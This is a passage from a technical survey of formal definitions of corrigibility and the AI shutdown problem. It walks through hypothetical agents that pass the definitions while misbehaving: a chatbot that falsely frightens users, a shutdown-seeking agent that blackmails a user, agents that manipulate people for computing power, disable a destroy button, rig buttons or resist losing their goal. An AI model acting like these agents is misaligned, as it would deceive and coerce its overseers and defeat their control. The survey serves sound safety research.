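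Another possible repair keeps the subtraction but adds a third draw from Q, v*, for the human's values in the second term. In both terms, her action then matches her values only by chance. The table applies all three formulas to the same example.

| Agent | Original formula | Subtracted term deleted | Third draw added | Value to the human in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
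| Does the opposite | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Produces the terrible outcome when action and values match, otherwise obeys | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 | −10 |
| Obeys, but makes the result worth −10 to the other set of values | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Ignores the human and produces something worth 2 to everybody | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three formulas rank the agent that does the opposite below the obedient one, which Turner's measure cannot do. The third draw also makes the catastrophic agent score lower than the obedient one, but it does not help with the agent in the fourth row, which gives the human what she asks for and spoils it for anyone who disagrees. Harms noticed in 2024 that the subtracted term might encourage this. He regarded the third draft as too complicated and still not a clean account of power.

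Harms concluded that people should use the formalism only as a cautionary tale. He kept the informal aim of building an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. He still thought this aim was simpler than specifying human values, and that a near miss would be easier to recover from. However, he had become less confident that developers could reach it by small corrections. The error had gone unnoticed for about a year, but by his own account few people had checked the mathematics.

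### A training target before the flaw was known

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) made the measure part of a research plan to train language models whose overriding objective is to empower a designated person to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would keep itself running only to remain useful to that person. If asked to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask about the timescale and acceptable methods, and make sure the person could change or stop the task.

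One of their five groups of training methods used reinforcement learning with a formal corrigibility metric as the reward, citing Harms's work. If developers had built an accurate version of the 2024 formula and trained a capable agent on it, the catastrophic agent would have received a higher reward than the obedient one. The other methods, such as training on examples of corrigible behaviour, do not depend on the formula. Harms had already recommended examples over formulas in 2024, because he trusted people to recognise incorrigible behaviour in a concrete case more than he trusted an equation.

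### Power as the ability to attain goals

Potham also worked with Jobst Heitzig on a measure that subtracts nothing. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed it as an objective for AI agents and gave algorithms for calculating it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived its form from a list of axioms. For each possible goal g, let C_g be the probability that a person would attain g if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power is

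I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1 and they suggest 2. Two goals that she can attain for certain give log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Eight goals that she can attain with probability 1/2 also give 1 bit, because each contributes only 1/4 to the sum. An agent that always does the opposite of what she wants reduces C_g to 0 for the goals it reverses, so they contribute nothing.

The agent's objective combines this quantity across people and over time, giving extra weight to the people who have the least. In some versions, the loss of one person's last bit of power outweighs any gain to another person who also started with one bit.

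The formula does not require the agent to know what anybody wants, but somebody has to choose the set of possible goals, and every goal in the set counts equally. If the set included every arrangement of the seven useless switches, this measure would favour the switches too. A person can reach 64 arrangements in three steps, which would score 6 bits, whereas the interface that serves her four real goals would score little more than 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an agent maximising this kind of measure can exploit the choice of goals.

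The agent is not fully corrigible either. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The robot usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects that people would use the buttons too often or would lose too much power without its help. It usually disables the destroy button, which would let people attain one more kind of goal but would end the robot's help for good if used. An agent that disables this button is not obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense if being destroyed counts as being shut down. The robot may also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would make everybody's goals harder to attain. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising differences between people's beliefs and the robot's own model of human behaviour.

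Heitzig and Potham do not want the robot to maximise their measure fully, because the measure probably misses some aspects of power. The robot instead chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits and β sets how strongly the robot maximises. With β = 1, an action that scores one bit more than another is twice as likely. This rule limits the effect of small errors in the measure, but an action whose score is ten bits too high becomes about a thousand times as likely as it should be.

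### Training on a measure and monitoring with it

Some developers already train on measures of this kind. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains assistants to write the text that would give a person little influence if she wrote it herself, which leaves the more consequential choices to her. It estimates her influence from how hard her next words are for a language model to predict. This estimate is only an upper limit, because unpredictable words may make no difference to anything she cares about.

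Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective. They propose using one of their results to monitor systems instead, because rewarding a system for a measurement corrupts the measurement. Let N be the number of possible goals, p the proportion of interactions in which users attain the goal they are pursuing, and k the average number of goals that an interaction satisfies, whether intended or not. If all the goals are equally likely, the information that interactions carry about users' goals is at least

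p log₂(pN/k) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − k/N)).

With four goals, p = 0.9 and k = 1, the formula gives about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. Records of past interactions can supply both p and k if they show what each user was trying to do. But the formula still gives about 0.42 bits if the system always satisfies one of the other three goals instead of the right one, so anyone monitoring the system also has to check whether p is higher than k/N, the success rate expected by chance.

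## Agents that pass the definitions without being safe or useful

Most definitions of corrigibility restrict what an agent may do without requiring it to achieve anything. An agent can therefore meet them while being useless, and sometimes while mistreating the people in charge of it. Four simple examples are an agent that always shuts down, one that asks about everything, one that frightens people, and one that wants to be shut down.

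### Always shutting down

Consider the chatbot that shuts down whatever its user says or wants. It meets all three conditions for shutdown instructability:

- Obedience requires P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. The system is off whatever H is, so the probability is 1.
- Vigilance fails only if E[U | pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa^H] and the user makes no request. Forcing a system to shut down changes nothing if it shuts down anyway, so the two sides are always equal and the user never needs to make a request.
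- Caution requires E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Closing the chatbot is worth 0.

The chatbot is also shutdown aligned, since P(S=0 | pa^H) = 1 for any information the user might have. It is beneficial because its expected utility equals that of forced shutdown, which is 0. Only caution and benefit depend on the setting. An agent that controls a hospital ventilator and switches itself off is still obedient and shutdown aligned, but it is neither cautious nor beneficial.

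The always-off agent satisfies every condition of the form "if X, the system shuts down", so a definition can exclude it only by requiring something other than shutdown. In the off-switch game, the agent has to wait for the human, so switching itself off does not count as deference. Thornley's neutral agent has to choose at random between a short run and a long one. Turner's measure of influence gives the always-off agent 0 bits because nothing the human does changes its behaviour.

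### Asking about everything and saying nothing

An assistant can also wait for approval of every action and never explain any of them. Such an assistant meets the deference and truthfulness conditions in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. U₁ (deference) is 1 because the assistant waits, and U₃ (truthfulness) is 1 because an empty message counts as truthful.

Suppose half the repairs the assistant proposes are worth 0.8 and half are worth −1. The human cannot tell them apart, so she expects −0.1 from approving one and refuses them all. If the assistant explained its proposals, she would approve only the good ones, for an average of 0.4 per proposal.

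The task reward may not be enough to make the assistant explain, because low impact ranks above the task. Suppose each completed repair changes the auxiliary measures enough to make U₄ equal to −½, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, as in the earlier example. The silent assistant then scores 10 + 6 = 16, and the assistant that explains scores 16 + ½ × (0.8 − 2.5) = 15.15.

The silent assistant is also shutdown instructable if a refusal counts as a shutdown request. It stops whenever the human refuses, she refuses whenever she should given what she knows, and stopping does no harm. If repairs were worthwhile on average, she could approve the harmful ones and still count as vigilant, like the operator of the silent warehouse robot.

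### Frightening people into asking

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells all its users that it is sending their conversations to their employers. They all ask it to shut down, and it does. The users count as vigilant because they always ask for shutdown, and the chatbot counts as obedient and aligned.

The caution condition may exclude this chatbot. Forced shutdown comes after the chatbot's first decision, so if the fright lowers each user's utility by 0.2, E[U_{S=0}] is −0.2. But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an instructable agent might manipulate the human into being vigilant if its other actions do enough good to compensate. If the chatbot first gives advice worth 0.3, E[U_{S=0}] rises to 0.1 and the chatbot is cautious. An honest, obedient chatbot that gave the same advice would be worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 to its users.

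Caution concerns an average, so an agent that does more good can do more harm through manipulation and still pass. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power.

A ban on causing shutdown requests excludes this chatbot more directly, but Soares and colleagues required only that the agent have no incentive to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. A chatbot that tells frightening stories because its training rewarded dramatic writing may have no such incentive, even if the stories lead every user to end the conversation. Nayebi's truthfulness condition excludes only frightening statements that are false.

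### Wanting to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposed building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make such an agent useful, its designers put barriers between it and shutdown, and remove them once it has completed its tasks. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that the agent can open only by cracking cryptographic codes. If the agent learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off instead of using this ability against people.

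Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing, and that an agent that aims to shut down has less reason to keep gathering resources. Once it has shut down, it can do nothing more, whereas an agent that has made a thousand paperclips may keep checking that it succeeded.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) developed a version in which the agent pursues a secondary goal of being helpful if it cannot shut down. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach, with the shutdown button between them. The designers make the inner sandbox just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the agent out. For instance, visiting a particular website could open it, so an agent that gained unrestricted internet access could shut down at once.

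A shutdown-seeking agent normally obeys a shutdown request, because shutdown is its goal. But it may not count as obedient if it has built helpers, because S=0 requires the helpers to be off too. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent promised shutdown in return for paperclips might build specialised AIs that do not seek shutdown. They expect the agent to make its helpers safe, since it would face the same risks in building AIs as people do.

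The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose the agent threatens to publish its user's private emails unless she asks it to shut down. If every user gives in, H and S are always 0, so the agent is obedient, ensures vigilance and is aligned. It is also cautious if the threat itself does no harm. Carey and Everitt argue that instructability prevents threats made to avoid shutdown, but it does not prevent threats made to obtain shutdown. Vigilance would fail only if some user refused to give in, because continuing would then be worse for her than shutdown.

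Thornley's ban on causing a press excludes this agent, but Thorstad dropped that ban. Thorstad's version does require the agent to "pursue goals competently", which a successful blackmailer does if the goals are the agent's own.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a slow way to reach shutdown. In their example, an agent that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. Suppose getting shut down this way takes one hour and finishing its work takes eight. If people respond to bad pictures by cutting its computing power so far that it can do almost nothing, and complete the shutdown only after 24 hours, finishing the work becomes the quicker route to shutdown. They add that a failed design can be shut down and corrected. Both replies are convincing for disturbing pictures, but less so for an agent that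 can do lasting harm before anyone responds.

Other dangers remain even if the agent does not manipulate anyone:

- Conitzer warns that it might shut itself down by "blowing up the world", or first create other AIs to make sure that it stays off. Obedience does not rule out the destructive route, but caution does unless enough good offsets the damage.
- It may resist losing its goal. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it could oppose attempts to remove its wish for shutdown and so "may not be especially corrigible". It then fails Hudson's definition, because it would act differently if its goal were certain to survive.
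- It might first help other AIs to shut down. Conitzer points out that evidential and functional decision theory could recommend this, since such help would be evidence that similar agents would do the same for it.
- It could spend all its time looking for a way out, or find one only after people had come to depend on it. In the second case, shutdown may have been harmless when people first tested the agent and harmful later.

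Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, but the proof needs strong assumptions. For every dangerous combination of abilities, a weaker combination must be enough to reach the button. Developers must test an AI between these two levels before building a stronger one, and that AI must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger AIs, but Conitzer doubts that they would, because they could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

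### Why the conditions fail

An agent can pass a condition because the condition never applies to it. A ban on false statements does not restrict an assistant that says nothing, and the weak form of obedience does not restrict a chatbot whose contented users never ask it to stop. Full obedience solves part of this problem by intervening on the request, but the always-off agent still passes because it shuts down under any such intervention.

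Other agents meet a condition by changing the human or her circumstances. The frightening chatbot changes what its users ask for. The indispensable chatbot takes its user's documents, which changes what she would lose by shutting it down. Both pass the vigilance condition because it is applied only to the human as she is after the agent has influenced her or her situation. The condition could instead use what she would have requested under a default policy, but then a request provoked by the agent's own misconduct may no longer count.

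The remaining cause is that the definitions don't require an agent to be useful. The always-off agent would still be useless even if every condition applied to it and it had no influence on anyone.

Some faults in the measures of influence have other causes. Turner's formula gives the highest score to an agent that does the opposite of what the human wants, because it measures only how strongly the agent depends on her. Harms's formula can give terrible outcomes a high score, because the agent can raise its score by lowering a term that the formula subtracts.

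### Whether usefulness belongs in the definition

Carey and Everitt treat corrigibility as a constraint. Their definitions allow unnecessary shutdowns, and usefulness is represented only in R, the separate function that their constrained optimisation algorithm maximises.

One argument for this separation is that poor performance and resistance to correction are different faults. If a robot arm drops half its parts but always stops on command, calling it incorrigible would obscure what needs to be fixed. The always-off agent is also useful because the algorithm works only if at least one policy meets the constraints. If shutting down before doing anything is harmless, the always-off policy meets them, so the algorithm always has a safe policy to return.

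Soares and colleagues, Thornley, and Thorstad all include usefulness in their requirements. Without it, the shutdown problem would hardly be difficult, because people could leave the machine switched off. Designers also can't tell a promising design from a useless one by checking for a property that a switched-off machine has.

There is also a practical argument for including usefulness, since a safety method only helps if it is adopted. Goldstein and Robinson observe that the safest option is to have no AI at all, and that firms have an incentive to avoid safety methods that make their products much less useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* similarly describes an agent that shuts itself down immediately as "fairly safe" but "not very useful".

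The two sides are partly answering different questions. A definition that describes whether people can correct an agent can leave out usefulness, which makes proofs simpler. A definition of a solution to the shutdown problem has to include usefulness, because otherwise switching the agent off would count as a solution.

### How well the usefulness clauses work

The fifth requirement of Soares and colleagues is that the agent otherwise maximise the programmers' ordinary utility function. This excludes the always-off agent if that function favours doing the work. Thornley's and Thorstad's wording is weaker because it does not specify whose goals the agent must pursue, so an agent whose goal is to be off pursues it competently by switching itself off. Thornley's later definition of neutrality requires the agent to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length. This excludes an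 agent that cares about nothing, but it still allows one that prefers bad results.

Carey and Everitt use the condition P(S=0) ≠ 1 in one of their theorems, but not in the definition of instructability. The condition excludes an agent that always shuts down, but allows one that helps one user in a million and shuts down for everyone else.

Another approach is to raise the standard for a beneficial policy, but this also changes which policies are cautious. Carey and Everitt note that zero utility can stand for whatever level is required. In the original chatbot example, honest obedience is worth ½ and shutdown 0. If the designers require at least ¼, they can subtract ¼ from every outcome, which makes honest obedience worth ¼ and shutdown −¼. The always-off chatbot is then no longer beneficial, but the honest chatbot is no longer cautious, because forced shutdown is now worth −¼ under every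 policy. A requirement for usefulness therefore needs a separate threshold from the one for caution.

Constrained optimisation only ranks useless agents lower, and it doesn't even do that if R contains a large enough bonus for manipulation, as in the earlier chatbot example.

Nayebi's condition C4 requires the assistant to maximise the task reward within the other limits, so an idle assistant fails if a permitted action would earn more reward. But if the designers assign some risk to every useful action and none to doing nothing, C2's limit on the loss of control rules out all the useful actions, and the idle assistant passes.

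Thorstad criticises the usefulness measure that Cullen and colleagues used for neutral agents, because the loss it overlooks has no upper limit. Suppose the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 100 in a long one. An agent that always takes the short run and collects the coin worth 2 gets a perfect score of 1. So do a neutral agent, which collects 51 on average, and an agent that always postpones shutdown, which collects 100. Scoring agents by the value they collect would separate them, but it would rank the agent that postpones shutdown first.

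The table compares these agents with those introduced earlier. It uses Carey and Everitt's causal form of non-obstruction, considering only changes that preserve vigilance. The silent assistant's user refuses every proposal, and every user gives in to the shutdown-seeking agent's threat. For the rigged button, the human's utility is the value of the task, and shutdown is worth 0.

| Agent | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive | Beneficial | Other definitions and measures |
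|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shuts down | Yes, if shutdown is harmless | Yes | Yes | Yes, if shutdown is harmless | Fails deference and neutrality |
| Asks about everything, says nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (0) | Passes deference and truthfulness |
| Frightens everyone into asking | Only if other benefits offset the fright | Yes | Yes | Only if other benefits offset the fright | Fails a ban on deliberately causing requests |
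| Seeks shutdown by threats | Yes, if the threat does no harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the threat does no harm | Fails a ban on causing requests, and Hudson's definition |
| Indispensable chatbot | No: not cautious | Yes | Yes | No (−2) | Fails Turner's original form of non-obstruction |
| Manipulates and inverts | No: disobedient | Yes | No | Yes (½) | Scores 1 bit on Turner's measure of influence |
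| Has no stop function; all users contented | Weakly | Yes | No | Yes (1) | Has no instrumental control incentive on the request |
| Silent warehouse robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (49), though some shelves collapse | Fails deference |
| Manipulates for a bonus, then obeys | No: vigilance fails | No | No | No (−¼) | Passes both forms of indifference, and neutrality |
| Rigs the button | No: disobedient | Yes | No | Yes | Passes utility indifference |
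| Does not manipulate, but does the opposite of each request | No: disobedient | No | No | No (−½) | Scores 1 bit on Turner's measure of influence |
| Produces a terrible outcome when action and values match | No shutdown in the model | No shutdown in the model | No shutdown in the model | No (−10) | Outscores the obedient agent on Harms's measure of power |

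## Where the definitions part from the informal idea

An agent can be useful and shutdown instructable without meeting the informal criteria that Soares and colleagues described in 2015. Those criteria cover correction in general, attempts to manipulate, the upkeep of safety measures and the behaviour of successors. Most of the formal definitions cover only what happens around one request to stop.

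### Repair, reporting and successors

Soares and colleagues accepted an agent that merely tells its programmers when a shutdown button breaks. Obedience, the condition that a request always leads to shutdown, is stricter. An agent that cannot repair the button's worn wiring fails this condition whether it reports the fault or hides it. The best defense of the condition is that a report usually restores control, because programmers who know about the fault can cut the power instead. Reporting can help the agent meet the condition only if the variable H covers every way of stopping the system, not just the button.

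The 2015 criteria also require any new agent to be corrigible itself, whereas the event S=0 requires only that subagents are off once the system has shut down. Suppose an agent builds ten helpers that all stop when it stops but don't obey orders given to them directly. A human who wants to stop one faulty helper has to stop all eleven machines. Designers can deal with this by giving each helper its own shutdown problem, but the definition does not require this.

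### Attempts and outcomes

The ban on attempted manipulation is harder to capture formally, because whether an action counts as an attempt depends on what the agent intends. Carey and Everitt accept that a direct formalisation of corrigibility would probably need a formal definition of intent.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer one. Roughly, an agent that does a intends to affect something if it would not have done a had a made no difference to that thing. Let a′ be an alternative action and O a set of variables. The agent intends to affect the variables in O if, for some a′,

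E[U^A_a] ≤ E[U^A_{a′, O_a}],

and no smaller part of O is enough to make this true. The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility if it does a′ but the variables in O turn out as they would have under a.

In the earlier button example, disabling the button is worth 9.5 and leaving it alone is worth 8.2. If no request were going to arrive either way, leaving it alone would be worth 10, and the agent would have no reason to disable it. The agent therefore intends to affect the request.

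The definition can distinguish between two agents that behave identically. The chatbot in the earlier example gets a bonus for flattery and talks half of its dissatisfied users out of asking it to stop. Suppose the bonus is 0.1, a continued conversation is worth 1 to the chatbot, and a request to stop closes the chat directly.

| What stays as it would be under flattery | Honesty, ordinary chatbot | Honesty, utility-indifferent chatbot |
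|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| The requests | 0.75 | 1 |
| The bonus | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| *Flattery, for comparison* | *0.85* | *1.1* |

The ordinary chatbot intends to affect both the requests and the bonus, because honesty would serve it as well as flattery only if both were fixed. The indifferent chatbot plans as if no request will come, so it intends only to get the bonus, and the lack of requests is a side effect. Vigilance excludes both chatbots, whereas a ban on intended influence would exclude only the ordinary one, although users fare equally badly with either.

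A definition of intent does cover failed attempts, which vigilance does not. Suppose a chatbot tells users that closing the window will delete their photos, and nobody believes it. The users' requests remain accurate, so the chatbot may still be shutdown instructable. But it intends to prevent requests under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which depends on the agent's own beliefs about what its action will do. The failed attempt matters because a more gullible user might believe the same claim.

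### Testing for intention

Carey and Everitt prefer a behavioural definition partly because people can test it without access to the agent's internals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* weakens this argument by proposing a behavioural test for intention. Testers guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes would have produced a change, the agent intended that outcome. The result agrees with a definition based on the agent's beliefs if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

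The paper applied this test to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended him to get medical attention.

The test can miss an intention or find one that isn't there. If testers guarantee only the requests, the ordinary chatbot in the table keeps flattering, because 0.85 is more than 0.75, and they wrongly conclude that it did not intend to influence the requests. To avoid this error, they would have to try every relevant combination of outcomes, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* concedes is infeasible in practice. The test may have found a false intention in GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused once the user added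 that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence may simply have helped GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach him.

Intention also depends on how the modeller divides the world into variables, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. Suppose a robot jams a radio channel, which silences a rival machine and blocks the shutdown signal. The robot gains 5 units of utility from silencing the rival and 1 from blocking the signal, and loses 2 from the act of jamming, for a total of 4. If the rival were silent anyway, the robot would do better not to jam, since it would get 5 instead of 4. In a model with separate variables for the two signals, the robot therefore intends only to silence its rival, but in a model with a single variable for whether the channel works, it intends to disable the whole channel, including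 the shutdown signal.

These problems make intention a poor replacement for vigilance, though it could still be a useful supplement. It would also need to be extended, because *The Reasons that Agents Act* covers only one decision and a shutdown problem involves two.

### Manipulation about other things

Vigilance protects only the decision about whether to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that an instructable agent can still influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, as long as it does enough good at the same time. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

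Suppose the cure is worth 100 to people and losing the computing power harms them by 30. Letting the agent run is worth 70 and shutting it down is worth 0, so a vigilant human does not have to stop it. An honest agent with the same cure would be worth 100, but the definition compares letting the original agent run only with shutting it down.

Applying the definition separately at each moment narrows this loophole. If the agent hands over the cure before it starts acquiring the computing power, the cure no longer depends on keeping the agent running. Continuing is then worth −30, and a vigilant human has to request shutdown. The agent can avoid this by holding back a part of the cure worth more than 30 until it has the computing power.

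People can still switch the agent off, and Carey and Everitt regard manipulation to avoid shutdown as the main kind of manipulation to worry about in the shutdown setting. That focus is reasonable for a definition of control over shutdown, but it gives less assurance that the agent meets the 2015 criterion, which forbids attempts to manipulate or deceive the programmers about anything.

Extending the ban to all intended influence would go too far. GPT-4 intended the man with chest pains to get help, and nobody would want to forbid that. A definition of manipulation has to separate honest persuasion from other kinds of influence, and neither vigilance nor intention does so.

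### The circularity argument

Vigilance and caution both contain the human's true utility function, U. This leads to an objection that Carey and Everitt raise against their own algorithm:

1. To check whether a policy ensures vigilance and is cautious, designers need U.
2. Designers who have U can build an agent that maximises it.
3. Such an agent has little need of instructions, including instructions to stop.
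4. Designers can therefore check the conditions only when they hardly need a corrigible agent.

The conclusion is awkward because corrigibility was supposed to protect people from errors in the utility function. Carey and Everitt reply that the definition still gives approximate methods an exact target. To encourage caution, they suggest penalties such as attainable utility preservation and future task regularisation, which favour actions with small or reversible effects.

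Such a penalty would discourage the chatbot from taking its user's documents without leaving copies, whether or not she values them, so it might also discourage the chatbot from permanently deleting her junk mail. The approximation doesn't require knowing her values, but because it ignores them, it will sometimes forbid harmless actions and allow harmful ones.

Two steps of the argument are also weaker than they look. Step 1 overstates what a check requires. Vigilance depends on which of two options is better given what the human knows, and caution depends on whether one average is negative. A person who cannot write down her utility function may still be able to judge both. For example, auditors could collect a hundred conversations that looked alike to their users, tell the users what the chatbot did next, and ask how much better or worse off they would have been if it had closed. This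 method works only after the event, and only for harms that people survive and recognise.

Step 3 assumes that a wrong goal is the only thing people need to correct. A controller that maximises the right function may still have a faulty sensor, and its operators may know about the fault when it doesn't. Carey and Everitt list errors in an agent's beliefs among the reasons for correcting it. The argument does show that nobody can use the definition directly as a recipe, and Carey and Everitt accept this.

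### What counts as shutdown

Obedience is defined without reference to the human's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Carey and Everitt write that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that directly switching off a system could be ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. They cite a 2014 paper by Orseau, which models multiple AIs that can be copied. Ideally, they write, shutdown would end the agent's influence on the world.

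The closest formal work concerns the death of an agent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied idealised agents that choose actions and receive percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. An agent dies when the environment sends it no further percept. If ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a, the probability of death at that step is

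1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a).

If the probabilities of all possible percepts add up to 0.99, for example, the agent has a 0.01 chance of dying. Martin and colleagues also defined death as a state that the agent can never leave, where it receives the same percept forever. They proved that the two definitions give every policy the same value if the reward in that state is 0.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, but in this model it can, because the reward for death stays at 0. An agent that knows its environment and expects a reward of 0.6 at every step will avoid certain death. If its designers subtract 1 from each reward, it expects −0.4 and seeks death instead. Designers could therefore make an agent resist or welcome shutdown without meaning to.

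Defining death by the agent's percepts also misclassifies the cases that worry Carey and Everitt. The building-site agent counts as dead once its percepts stop, even if its machinery keeps running. A network controller still counts as alive during a two-hour handover to human operators, even though it is doing what they asked. To make S match what overseers need, designers have to specify which programs it covers and how long a handover may take.

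Another option is to leave the matter to human judgement. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) counts an agent as destroyed if a person, given the history of its interactions and asked whether it seems to have been destroyed, would say yes with probability above 0.9. The paper acknowledges that this definition may be too narrow in some respects and too weak in others. A similar question about shutdown could handle the slow handover, since a person would understand what the controller was doing, but it would not reveal a copy running somewhere that the history does not show.

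### Whose request counts

The shutdown problem has one human with one utility function. Suppose instead that three people share a system whose continued operation is worth 1 to two of them and −3 to the third. If U is the total, continuing is worth −1. Under majority rule the system keeps running, so the group is not vigilant, even though both people in the majority voted for what was good for them.

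If any one person in the group can stop the system, the group is vigilant as long as everyone who expects to lose by continuing asks it to stop. This is because a negative total requires at least one person with a negative share, and she will ask. The disadvantage is that one person can also stop a system that is worth 3 to each of the others and −1 to her. Vigilance permits this because it allows unnecessary requests.

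Some requests are also malicious. Carey and Everitt accept that designers may have to limit what users can demand. They suggest that control by a democratic process might be better, although it too could produce inappropriate requests. Such limits fit poorly with the definition of obedience, under which an agent that ignores a saboteur's request to shut down a hospital is disobedient unless the model excludes the saboteur from H. The definition does not specify who belongs in H.

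### One request or many corrections

Soares and colleagues wanted programmers to be able to alter a system as well as turn it off. Carey and Everitt focus on requests to stop, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

The definitions differ from the informal idea of corrigibility when somebody wants to redirect an agent. Suppose a robot paints a wall blue although its owner asked for red. She values red at 1, blue at 0.5 and shutdown at 0. The robot is shutdown instructable because it stops whenever she tells it to, she has no need to stop it, and stopping does no harm. It can still ignore her choice of colour as long as she prefers blue to shutdown.

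She could reply by shutting it down, changing its instructions and starting it again. In principle, people can make any correction this way, which is a good reason to solve shutdown first. But it only works if restarts cause little disruption and people know how to rewrite the goal, and an electricity network might not withstand a restart for every revision. Holtman's input terminal and Hudson's transformation deal with repeated changes of goal more directly, under the assumptions described earlier.

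### Whether to call the result corrigibility

Because the formal definitions differ from the informal idea in so many ways, researchers disagree about whether to call the properties they have proved "corrigibility". Turner and Holtman argued about this online in 2021, after Holtman had claimed in a 2019 paper to add corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility-maximising agents.

Turner objected that Holtman's abstract reads as a claim about how such agents would behave once deployed, whereas Holtman had proved that an agent satisfies certain formal properties, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. Turner himself wrote "POWER" in capitals for a formal quantity and "power" for the ordinary idea, then argued separately that the first is a reasonable stand-in for the second. He also doubted that anyone knew how to make an advanced agent distinguish people pressing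 a button from a rock falling on it.

Holtman answered that mathematicians routinely give ordinary words technical meanings, and that the paper defines the word by listing six properties, five of them from 2015. The abstract also restricts the proof to "non-hostile universes". The design deliberately stops the agent after any button press, even one caused by a rock. Holtman preferred an occasional accidental shutdown to relying on a system that has to recognise a human press in an emergency. Holtman thought Turner was judging the paper against a hope for perfect safety that no proof could fulfil. Turner replied that he had read only about six pages and was judging the abstract, not the paper's contribution.

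Holtman is right that a proof with stated conditions is worth having, and the reply about the rock answers the objection for that design, but Turner has the better case about the name. By Holtman's own account, the 2015 paper left its list of requirements open, so meeting them all is necessary for corrigibility but may not be sufficient. Holtman later avoided the word "corrigibility" in technical papers where possible, because researchers used it for so many different things. Carey and Everitt gave their property a new name, shutdown instructability, and describe it as a variant of corrigibility.
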